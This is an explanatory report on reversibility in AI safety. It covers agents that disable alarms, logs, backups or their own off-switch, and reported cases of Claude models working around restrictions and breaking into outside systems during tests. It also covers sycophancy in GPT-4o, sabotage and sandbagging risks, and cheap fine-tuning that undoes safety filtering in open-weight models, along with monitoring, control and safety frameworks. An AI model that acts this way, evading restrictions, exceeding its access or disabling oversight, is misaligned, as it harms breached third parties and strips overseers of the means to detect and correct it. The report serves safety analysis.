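Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the wider set of incidents. Claude also ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said most of the incidents showed "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. It judged their real-world impact to be minimal. The lack of harm helps explain how such actions can go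 unnoticed, because people who aren't harmed have little reason to complain.

Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Without web access, a model can't send a false tip, even if no one is monitoring it.

A more serious failure took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of model activity. The search missed some other transcripts that involved internet access.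 Anthropic came across these in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator, and through them found the fourth case, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review more closely, and Claude found no other case of similar severity.

Srikumar argued that monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. It caught one here, but only after someone searched the right records, and only because those records still existed. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, it might never have learned of the January case. Companies therefore need to keep records for at least as long as a failure might go unnoticed, which can be much longer than they expect.

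People often rely on the agent to tell them about a problem, so a failure can go unnoticed if it doesn't. Suppose a manager asks the customer-service agent to copy last month's orders to an archive. The agent copies all but one of the files and reports that it has finished. The missing file could still be restored from a backup, but the agent's report gives the manager a reason not to check. A separate program that counts the files in both places would find the gap that night, even if the agent never mentioned it.

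### Damage to the means of correction

Suppose the agent is trying to free up storage and shortens the time that the company keeps backups from 30 days to 7. Anyone can change the setting back in a minute, but that doesn't bring back the deleted backups. If the agent has been replacing correct phone numbers with wrong ones for 20 days, the company has lost its only copies of 2,600 of the correct numbers.

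Other changes to a company's safeguards can look just as minor:

| What the agent does | Effect on other failures |
|---|---|
| Turns off an alarm | The detection lag grows. |
| Stops recording its changes | Staff can't tell which records to repair. |
| Deletes older backups | The undo window shrinks. |
| Removes an administrator's access | Repairs take longer to start. |
| Disables its own off-switch | Failures continue while staff look for another way to stop it. |

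Such a change can matter much more than its direct cost suggests. In the earlier cost example, database deletions cost the company an average of $1.25 per action while the alarm worked. If the agent turns off the alarm and nobody discovers the deletions in time, the average rises to $100.05. At 1,000 actions a day, leaving the alarm off for one day costs the company an extra $99,000 or so on average, even though switching it back on costs nothing.

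Monitoring is a sensible response to a recoverable failure because someone can find the failure and repair it. That reason no longer applies if the failure disables the monitoring or the means of repair. This is the main argument for treating such damage like an irreversible harm, however small it looks. The damage can also go unnoticed, since a log that the agent has switched off will not record what happens next.

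Christiano's definition of low stakes includes a similar condition. AI systems must be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or seize control of resources, because developers could otherwise lose the chance to retrain them before something irreversible happened. In the formula, a delay in retraining raises k for every later decision. If retraining becomes impossible, the formula sets no useful limit.

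A simple test of reversibility can miss this kind of damage. Relative reachability, for example, did not stop a simulated agent from disabling its off-switch. A company that asks only whether someone can restore a setting can miss the same kind of damage.

Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades loss of control over AI systems by severity and persistence. Grading persistence separately is useful because a score based only on early harm can miss whether a failure is still correctable. If one agent disables its off-switch for an hour and another disables it permanently, both may do the same amount of harm on the first day, but the company can still correct only the agent whose off-switch works again.

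Kulveit and colleagues apply the argument to society. They warn that gradual disempowerment could undermine the ways people normally correct a bad course, and could cause harms that people don't recognise. Voters might find that a policy had failed, for instance, but no longer have enough influence over the government to change it. An otherwise recoverable loss of influence could then become permanent.

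Requiring a person to approve every change to a log or backup would go too far. Companies routinely delete old records to save space and comply with privacy law, and reviewers who see hundreds of requests to do so will soon stop reading them. Damage to one log is also easy to repair if another system keeps an independent copy. Whether a change needs approval should depend on whether someone would still discover the damage in time without relying on anything the agent has damaged.

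For most agents, the company can withhold the permissions instead. The customer-service agent needs to add entries to a log but never to change or delete them. It has no reason to touch backup settings, alarms, staff access or its own off-switch, so the company can block those actions with almost no effect on its work.

An agent that maintains computer systems may need some of these permissions for its job. The company can use an outside check, such as a separate service that receives a signal from the log every minute and alerts staff when the signal stops. Staff would learn of the damage within minutes, even if the agent failed to report it. If the agent can't reach the alert service or the spare copies, staff can repair the log like any other recoverable failure.

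Correcting a failure also depends on having people who can do the work. After two years of letting an agent answer customers, a company may have nobody left who knows how to process a refund by hand. No alarm will go off when that knowledge is lost, but the company can check for the loss by switching the agent off for a day and having staff do the work. This also shows how long a real recovery would take, just as a test restore from a backup does.

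## Releasing, withdrawing and losing control of a model

A developer's ability to withdraw a model depends mainly on who holds its weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it. A company can switch off its customer-service agent for a day, but the developer of the underlying model may be unable to switch off the model because other people may have copies of it.

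| Situation | What the developer can still change | What it can't take back | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use inside the company** | The model, its permissions and whether it runs at all | Actions on outside systems, and anything staff have already built on its work | Narrow permissions, monitoring, secure weights |
| **Hosted service** | The version, its instructions, its filters and who has access | Answers already given | An earlier version to return to, monitoring, filters for the worst misuse |
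| **Published weights** | Later versions only | Every downloaded copy | Tests of what the model can do after someone has altered it |
| **Stolen weights** | Its own security | The thief's copy | Strong security from the start of training |

Even internal use, which looks the safest because staff can stop the model at any moment, can cause harm that stopping the model does not undo. Claude's break-ins and its false police tip all happened during Anthropic's own tests and internal use. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of OpenAI's safety policy, notes that a model working against its developer might take catastrophic actions so rarely that it takes none during testing. Good test results would then be weak evidence of how the model will behave in its first month of real work, so the developer also has to limit how much damage a single action could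 do.

### Taking back a hosted model

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff knew by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

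The repair worked because OpenAI had kept the earlier version and controlled every copy of the new one, but OpenAI could not take back four days of answers. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT answered, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." Someone who really had an eating disorder could have received the same reply and been harmed before Monday's rollback.

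OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before launch, but the results were misleading because the trial measured whether people liked the new version, and people like flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and it launched the update because users had reacted well. It has since promised to let concerns like the testers' block a launch even when other test results are good.

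Withdrawing a model causes problems of its own. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who had come to rely on the older model for company, and OpenAI restored it for paying users within days. Few people had time to get attached to April's faulty version, but by August GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 15 months. OpenAI could switch it off as easily as before, although doing so had become much more disruptive for users.

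Businesses that build products on a hosted model can depend on it just as much. A developer that counts on withdrawing a model as a safeguard therefore needs a substitute that people can switch to the same day, because an emergency leaves no time to give notice.

### When the first misuse is small, and when it isn't

Stein-Perlman argues that misuse of a hosted model for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons is relatively low-stakes, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before any large-scale misuse happens. The developer can then withdraw the model.

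This argument works well for fraud. Suppose criminals use a model to steal $1 million a day. If the developer notices and cuts them off after five days, the victims lose $5 million instead of the $365 million they would have lost in a year. This is a low-stakes situation in Christiano's sense.

The argument that a developer can withdraw a model if it is misused is a bad one when the misuse could kill a million people the first time it works. Withdrawing the model after that attack would prevent only later ones. The attackers might also use the model for just a few weeks of planning, save its answers on their own computers, and strike months later. The developer would then see no sign of misuse until it was too late for a withdrawal to help. If 50 capable groups each had a 1% chance of succeeding unnoticed, the chance of at least one success would be about 40%.

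Stein-Perlman accepts much of this in a footnote. The fact that users have rarely got around a developer's safeguards is weak evidence about whether a sophisticated team could do so with a new model. Stein-Perlman concludes that such a record makes no sense as a test where misuse by even one team would be unacceptable.

A reversible release can therefore cause irreversible harm, so the choice between preventing and monitoring has to depend on whether the harm can be reversed. For fraud, monitoring and withdrawal may be enough. Requests that could contribute to mass casualties need to be caught before the user gets an answer, which is possible on a hosted service. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that developers who offer access only through their own servers can run classifiers on what users ask and what the model answers.

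Hosting doesn't fully prevent copying either, because a developer can train one model on the answers of another, which is called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the American science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, whose weights are public. If he is right, Anthropic could withdraw Fable, but some of its abilities would remain in Kimi K3, which nobody can withdraw.

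### Publishing the weights

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o rollback with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. People download gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could make it harder to find by no longer offering it, but existing copies would still work.

Once a developer has released a model openly, fixing a fault depends on whether the people with copies want it fixed. If the model flattered its users, the developer could publish a better version and most businesses would switch, but a criminal who values a model for its help with fraud would keep the old one. Users can also remove any filter that runs alongside the model, and retrain the model. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already altered thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and altered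 image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Moonshot took some precautions before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn of 2026. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had grown steadily during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in the later, trial-and-error phase. It removed both for the open release and kept ordinary coding tasks. Then it compared versions on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

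| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. This may be partly because K3.1 Pro started with whatever K3 already knew, since it is K3 with further training, according to Moonshot's Kimi blog. Casper and colleagues also list hacking among the abilities that filtering may not be able to limit, because people who defend software need much of the same knowledge.

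Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The company pointed out that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That comparison understates the risk of releasing weights, because the makers of closed models can still watch for attackers and cut them off. The comparison with DeepSeek is a better defence. If anyone can already download a model that scores 85.7%, releasing another that scores 81% adds less risk. But if every developer measures itself against the latest open release, one careless release permanently raises the limit for all of them. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, warned that open models' growing hacking abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

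Open release also has benefits that a closed model can't match. Outside researchers can examine and alter the model itself, as they did for safety research after the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1. Open release keeps power over AI from concentrating in a few companies. Moonshot adds that it lets more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention.

Some of these benefits exist only because nobody can undo the release. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can't lose it overnight the way ChatGPT's users lost GPT-4o, and a scientist can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model ten years later. A rule that treats irreversibility only as a drawback leaves out these benefits. They are a strong reason to publish a model if the worst altered version of it would be tolerable, so developers need to test altered versions before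 release, but few do. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported deliberately retraining it for harmful uses before release.

### Whether filtering survives retraining

Filtering is attractive for open models because a user can't switch it off. However, the user can still teach the model what was filtered out through fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on chosen material.

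In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed material about dangerous biology. In the stricter version, an automatic filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8 to 10% of documents. The models did about as well on other subjects as models trained without the filtering. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (pieces of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier defences, applied after the main training, had usually failed within several hundred steps.

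A defence that greatly improves on weak ones can still be cheap to defeat. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in computing time, and that reversing the filter costs less than $100. They also ran their own test on models that predict the structure and behaviour of proteins. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and barely affected other tasks. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance.

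In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the gap harder to fill. They filtered medical text out of the training data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. In their largest model, this made the fine-tuning needed to match an unfiltered model about twenty times greater, with little effect on general ability. The effect grew with model size, from a threefold increase in their smallest model.

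| Safeguard | Parameters | Fine-tuning to undo it | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of dangerous biology (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | Up to 305 million tokens | Under $100 |
| Filtering of viral proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | 3 billion | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | $47 to $79 |
| Filtering of medical text (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | 0.10 million tokens | Under 1 cent |
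| Filtering plus suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens | About 4 cents |

The last two costs are rough estimates. They assume six calculations per parameter for each token, a common rule of thumb, and the price of computing time that Maiwald and colleagues used. The studies also define recovery differently. After a longer attack, Glarou and Jaggi's model was still worse at medical questions than the model with filtering alone, so 4 cents understates what a full recovery would cost. But a safeguard can become 20 times stronger and still cost less than a dollar to remove.

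Model size may help more. Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery became more expensive as their models grew, and they think the cost could become an obstacle for much larger ones. If cost rose in proportion to the number of parameters, a $50 attack would cost about $20,000 on a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. A state or a well-funded criminal group could still afford that, even if a curious teenager couldn't.

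These prices don't include the work of finding suitable data or the skill to use it. For viral proteins, most of the data is public. Skill is also a weak barrier, because one capable person can fine-tune the model and publish the result for everyone else, and the developer could not recall that copy either.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the models answered well. A second defence, which scrambles how a model processes dangerous topics, prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with the supplied text. However, someone who can find the right abstract has less need of the model.

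Filtering is therefore worth doing for open models, since it stops casual misuse and O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% of the computing power that training did. But it only delays a determined attacker, so it doesn't count as structural prevention. Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling access to the most dangerous data. Their models learned little about a viral family without data from that family, so keeping such data from the public could also stop attackers from recovering the filtered knowledge.

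### When someone steals the weights

Theft can make a hosted release irreversible. The thief gets the model but not the classifiers and account checks that run on the developer's servers. A developer that relied on these safeguards may not have filtered its training data, which would make the stolen model more dangerous than one prepared for open release. The public also gets none of the benefits of openness, since the thief has no reason to share the model.

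After a theft, the developer can close the security hole, warn the authorities and use its own copy to find and fix software flaws that the thief might exploit. None of this affects the stolen copy, so developers need to put safeguards in place before a theft. Stein-Perlman suggests making it very hard even for a developer's own staff to download the weights. Limiting how fast data can leave the building would also help, by giving staff time to notice a theft. A 3-terabyte model takes about eight hours to copy at 100 megabytes per second, but more than a month at 1 megabyte per second.

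Security has to be in place before training starts, because the weights are worth stealing well before release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, the company he runs, had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. His two main reasons were to improve alignment and to better secure the weights, and he said no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

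### Releasing in stages

A developer can delay the irreversible step by widening access gradually, from its own staff to selected customers, then to a public service and perhaps to open weights. Waiting is valuable because the developer can learn from each stage while it can still stop. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted service from October 23 and promised to publish the weights by November 4, but it could still have changed its mind until it published them.

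Engineers have proposed compromises between hosting a model and releasing it openly. One is to give users most of the model and keep the rest on the developer's server. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct the withheld part if it is small, and that constant communication between the two parts slows the model down. Another is to publish the model in encrypted form, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters. For now, the practical choice for developers is whom to give access.

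Anthropic split access this way on November 9, 2026, when it released one underlying model as two products. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. If one of them misuses it, Anthropic can end that customer's access without affecting the others, so a withdrawal would be far less painful than GPT-4o's. But Anthropic could not take back the customer's knowledge of a software flaw it had already found.

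A company can also stage its own internal use of a model. Amodei announced that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. The delay makes sense because a faulty model that helps build its successor could pass on the fault, and switching off the older model would not remove the fault from the newer one.

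Whether a two-week wait is long enough depends on how quickly testing finds problems. If staff find half of a model's remaining serious faults every five days, they will find about 86% before the wait ends. If finding half takes a month, they will find only about 28%. Anthropic did not discover a January break-in until August. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious within three days, but only once the public was using the model. Two weeks of varied use by several hundred staff, on work they could discard without harm, would probably reveal more than standard tests over the same period.

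## Reversibility in company safety frameworks and law

The largest AI developers have published frameworks that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses reversibility to decide which dangers belong on the list. OpenAI tracks a danger most closely, with tests before each major release, only if it meets five criteria:

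- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a way in which advanced AI would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** Nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
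- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People feel the severe harm at once, or it is inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

The fifth criterion covers more than irreversible harm, because a danger can meet it in either of two ways.

| | Someone could repair it | Nobody could repair it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | Meets the criterion: a cyberattack stops card payments across a continent for three days. | Meets the criterion: an attack on a chemical plant's safety controls kills thousands. |
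| **Slow** | Fails the criterion: lenders' AI systems overcharge millions of people a little each month, and the lenders can refund them. | Meets the criterion: an AI system gradually gains so much control that nobody can shut it down. |

Including sudden, repairable harm makes sense because monitoring works only if some time passes between the start of a failure and the worst of the damage. In the payments example, engineers restore everything by the fourth day, but shops have already lost three days of sales.

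The severity criterion partly overlaps with the fifth. Because nobody can reverse a death, the fifth criterion excludes deadly dangers only if they are slow and someone could stop them partway. It matters more for financial harm, which people can often compensate for.

A danger has to meet all five criteria, a requirement Mowshowitz objected to in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. It could be a problem because the second criterion would exclude an irreversible danger that nobody knows how to test for, although a lack of tests is a reason for more caution. OpenAI partly deals with this through a separate list of research categories, which includes a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards. If a model that is dangerous in some other way turns out to have this ability, OpenAI's safeguards have to withstand it.

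### What follows from tracking

OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release, and must protect the model against theft while developing it. A model at the Critical threshold would create a new kind of danger, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a novel pathogen. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, and must halt further development until it has specified them.

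OpenAI lists the third area, self-improvement, partly because rapid self-improvement is "potentially irremediable", since new dangers could appear faster than people could find and fix them. OpenAI similarly worries that a model able to hack its way out of its sandbox or past its monitors might leave the company unable to track any other danger. Models at the High threshold for hacking therefore also need safeguards against their own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use.

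Besides barriers, the framework's safeguards include monitoring that catches malicious users before they have done "an unacceptable scale of harm". Monitoring is an awkward fit for the dangers on the framework's list, which were chosen partly for being instantaneous, and it works only if staff notice the preparations for an attack in time.

OpenAI also doesn't specify how certain it must be that its safeguards work. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman concluded that the framework therefore commits OpenAI to little. A safeguard that stops 90% of attacks and one that stops 99.9% could both count as "sufficient", depending on who decides.

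### The first model at the Critical threshold

The Critical threshold had its first real test on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the threshold for hacking. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.

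OpenAI paused the activities on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements and let others continue. Separately, it had paused some training for two weeks after agents in one of its security tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold while smaller ones went ahead.

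| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability |
| August 18 | Announced stricter monitoring and isolation, with the largest training run still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted that run under new security requirements |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra met the threshold |
| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

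This may well comply with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI itself decides when that condition is met, so the halt can be short or partial. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting it on August 18. The release came 16 days later, and the April 2025 version is still the latest OpenAI has published.

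The pauses had a downside, and OpenAI used the time to add barriers as well as monitoring. It isolated risky work from the internet so that one break-in would not be enough to let a model out. It also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

The isolation was necessary because monitoring can be too slow to prevent harm. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. Staff are then expected to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The model could therefore keep going for about an hour. That may be soon enough to interrupt a long attack, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so in nine seconds.

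For the public release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that stop suspicious actions without waiting for staff. The company also limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, at first to a small group of testers. In one set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt on Astra independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting past the refusals within eight attempts, but would still have to get past the classifiers.

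OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave on its own. It gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and left the surrounding security systems exposed as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This result is encouraging, but a model that recognised the bait would also have left it alone.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, arranges safeguards by stage. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protection against misuse at release. Containment is therefore tightest when staff know least about what a new model can do.

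### How persuasion left the list and came back

The first version of the Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion. Its Critical threshold described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 and chose to address persuasion through its usage policies, which prohibit political manipulation, and its investigations of misuse.

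OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" in its framework, which covers only dangers that meet a specific definition of severe harm. It also wrote that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society. It did not name the criterion that persuasion failed, but from the passage it appears to be the definition of severe harm, which concerns the number of deaths and the amount of damage. The change would fit the sorting rule if OpenAI had moved persuasion from prevention to monitoring because the harm is repairable, but OpenAI did not give that reason.

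Mowshowitz finds this argument unconvincing. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he accepts that society has to deal with many forms of persuasion but points out that no social response could cope with a model at the old Critical threshold. Someone has to check for such a model before it exists, which was the framework's purpose.

OpenAI returned to persuasion a year later in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The four dangers it covers are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and "harmful manipulation". Its threshold for severity is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

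In the new document, OpenAI argues that many of the risks of manipulation, such as influence operations, are best addressed by measures like monitoring after release rather than by testing models beforehand. It describes this approach as exploratory. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be for the other three dangers, but it is still developing a way to assess manipulation.

There is a good case for monitoring influence operations on a hosted model. A campaign needs thousands of messages, which gives OpenAI thousands of chances to spot it, and the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion found almost no effect. But a test before release could show what people might do with a model, while monitoring shows only what they are already doing. Testing matters most if the developer intends to publish the weights, because it can't monitor other people's copies.

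Whether monitoring is enough also depends on the purpose of the manipulation, because harm to an election becomes permanent on voting day. OpenAI's document puts election interference in the same category as slower campaigns to influence opinion, so sorting harms by reversibility would require splitting that category.

### Anthropic's test for irreversible sabotage

Anthropic has moved away from a fixed commitment to pause development and deployment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's framework committed it to pausing both if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will not commit to following all the recommendations alone, because it argues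 that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Irreversibility is part of Anthropic's threshold for AI systems that work in important places, such as inside an AI company, and could sabotage that work. The company is concerned about sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". In a list of the evidence a developer might need, it adds that irreversible sabotage would generally be "unnoticed".

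This definition makes reversibility depend largely on detection. Suppose a model adds misleading examples to the training data for its successor. If staff notice within a week, they can remove the examples and train on clean data. If nobody notices, the successor may learn the same fault, help to train the next model, and write part of the safety analysis meant to find the problem. Whether the same act is reversible therefore varies between companies, depending on how well each one monitors its models.

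The word "generally" matters because some sabotage is irreversible even if people see it happen. A model that sends its own weights to an outside server has caused permanent harm by the time anyone detects it. Better detection would not help, so the company needs a barrier that blocks the transfer.

For the sabotage threshold, Anthropic plans to publish reports describing its models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk. The barriers, including restrictions on what models can access and reviews of the code they write, are mostly listed as recommendations, which Anthropic expects to meet but does not guarantee. A rule that prevents irreversible failures would make the barriers a firmer commitment than the reports.

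Anthropic's plan for biological weapons relies more on prevention. The company commits to keeping classifiers that block dangerous requests, along with access controls and protection against theft. Once AI can do most AI research, it plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". Anthropic still listed the July 2026 version as current when it updated its policy page on December 2.

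In practice, Anthropic uses barriers against its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) has separate sections on monitoring after the fact and on "blocking interventions", which include sandboxes, reviews of code changes and classifiers. The report also makes separate arguments that catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated, one for reversible threats and one for irreversible threats. This is the closest any of these companies comes to organising a safety argument by reversibility.

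The report also has a separate category for "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks. Staff could redo any one of those tasks, but they may never find a single failure large enough to investigate. This is Christiano's problem of harm done in many tiny pieces, and because of it, a threat that counts as reversible can still need its own argument.

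Gates for irreversible harm need monitoring of their own, because a gate can also fail by not being switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not cover its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. A classifier's miss rate does not include conversations it never reads. The company could have found the gap much sooner by regularly sending a harmless test request through each route into its models and raising an alarm if the classifier failed to respond.

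### Google DeepMind and Meta

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. The size of the harm implies irreversibility, which the framework does not test separately. If a model reaches one of these levels, DeepMind reviews the case for its safety before release. DeepMind has also proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning to catch deception, but notes that this will stop being enough if models learn to reason in ways people can't follow.

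DeepMind's September version also added a capability level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The level covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. DeepMind thus chose to test beforehand for much the same danger that OpenAI had chosen to monitor afterwards.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, mentions irreversibility in almost the same words as OpenAI, which credits Meta's framework as an influence. Its main commitments are barriers to release and development. Meta will not release a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, and it will stop developing a model that would uniquely enable such an attack if it cannot reduce the risk. Barriers suit a company that has published the weights of many models, because its last chance to prevent misuse comes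 before release.

| Framework | Where irreversibility appears | Strongest barrier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | One of two ways to meet the fifth criterion | A halt in development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | In the threshold for sabotage by AI systems | Classifiers and access controls against biological weapons |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Implied by the severity of the harm | A safety review before release |
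| Meta, February 2025 | In a criterion like OpenAI's | No release, or an end to development |

None of these companies sorts every failure by reversibility. They first select a few catastrophic dangers and then combine barriers and monitoring for each. Deleting a customer database does too little harm to be covered by any of the frameworks, even if nobody can restore the data.

### How European law defines a reversible outcome

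The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes reversibility one of the criteria for adding uses of AI to its high-risk list. Under Article 7, the European Commission can add uses to the list and must consider how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, taking into account the technical means available. Outcomes with an adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible.

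This addition sets a general rule where engineers would usually judge reversibility case by case. Suppose an AI system wrongly rejects someone's application for housing benefit because of their ethnic origin, and an official corrects the decision the next day. Under Article 7, the error is not easily reversible because it affected a fundamental right, even though an engineer would call it recoverable. In effect, a developer cannot use a quick correction to argue that such an error is minor.

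That protects people from developers who take too narrow a view of repair, but it also makes the criterion less useful for comparing dangers. Almost every use that lawmakers might consider high-risk affects health, safety or rights. If all of them count as hard to reverse, lawmakers can't use the criterion to distinguish a wrong decision that lasts a day from one that causes someone to lose their home.

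Article 7 guides the Commission and does not specify which actions a company should block. Companies must meet a set of duties before selling a system on the list. Under these duties, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to ignore, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system. The law therefore requires companies to prevent failures and to make more of them recoverable.

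The Act uses irreversibility differently in its definition of a serious incident. A death counts, as does serious harm to health, property or the environment, but a disruption of critical infrastructure must be "serious and irreversible". If an AI system cuts off a city's water for two days and engineers then restore it, the disruption may not count, although the incident could still count if people became seriously ill.

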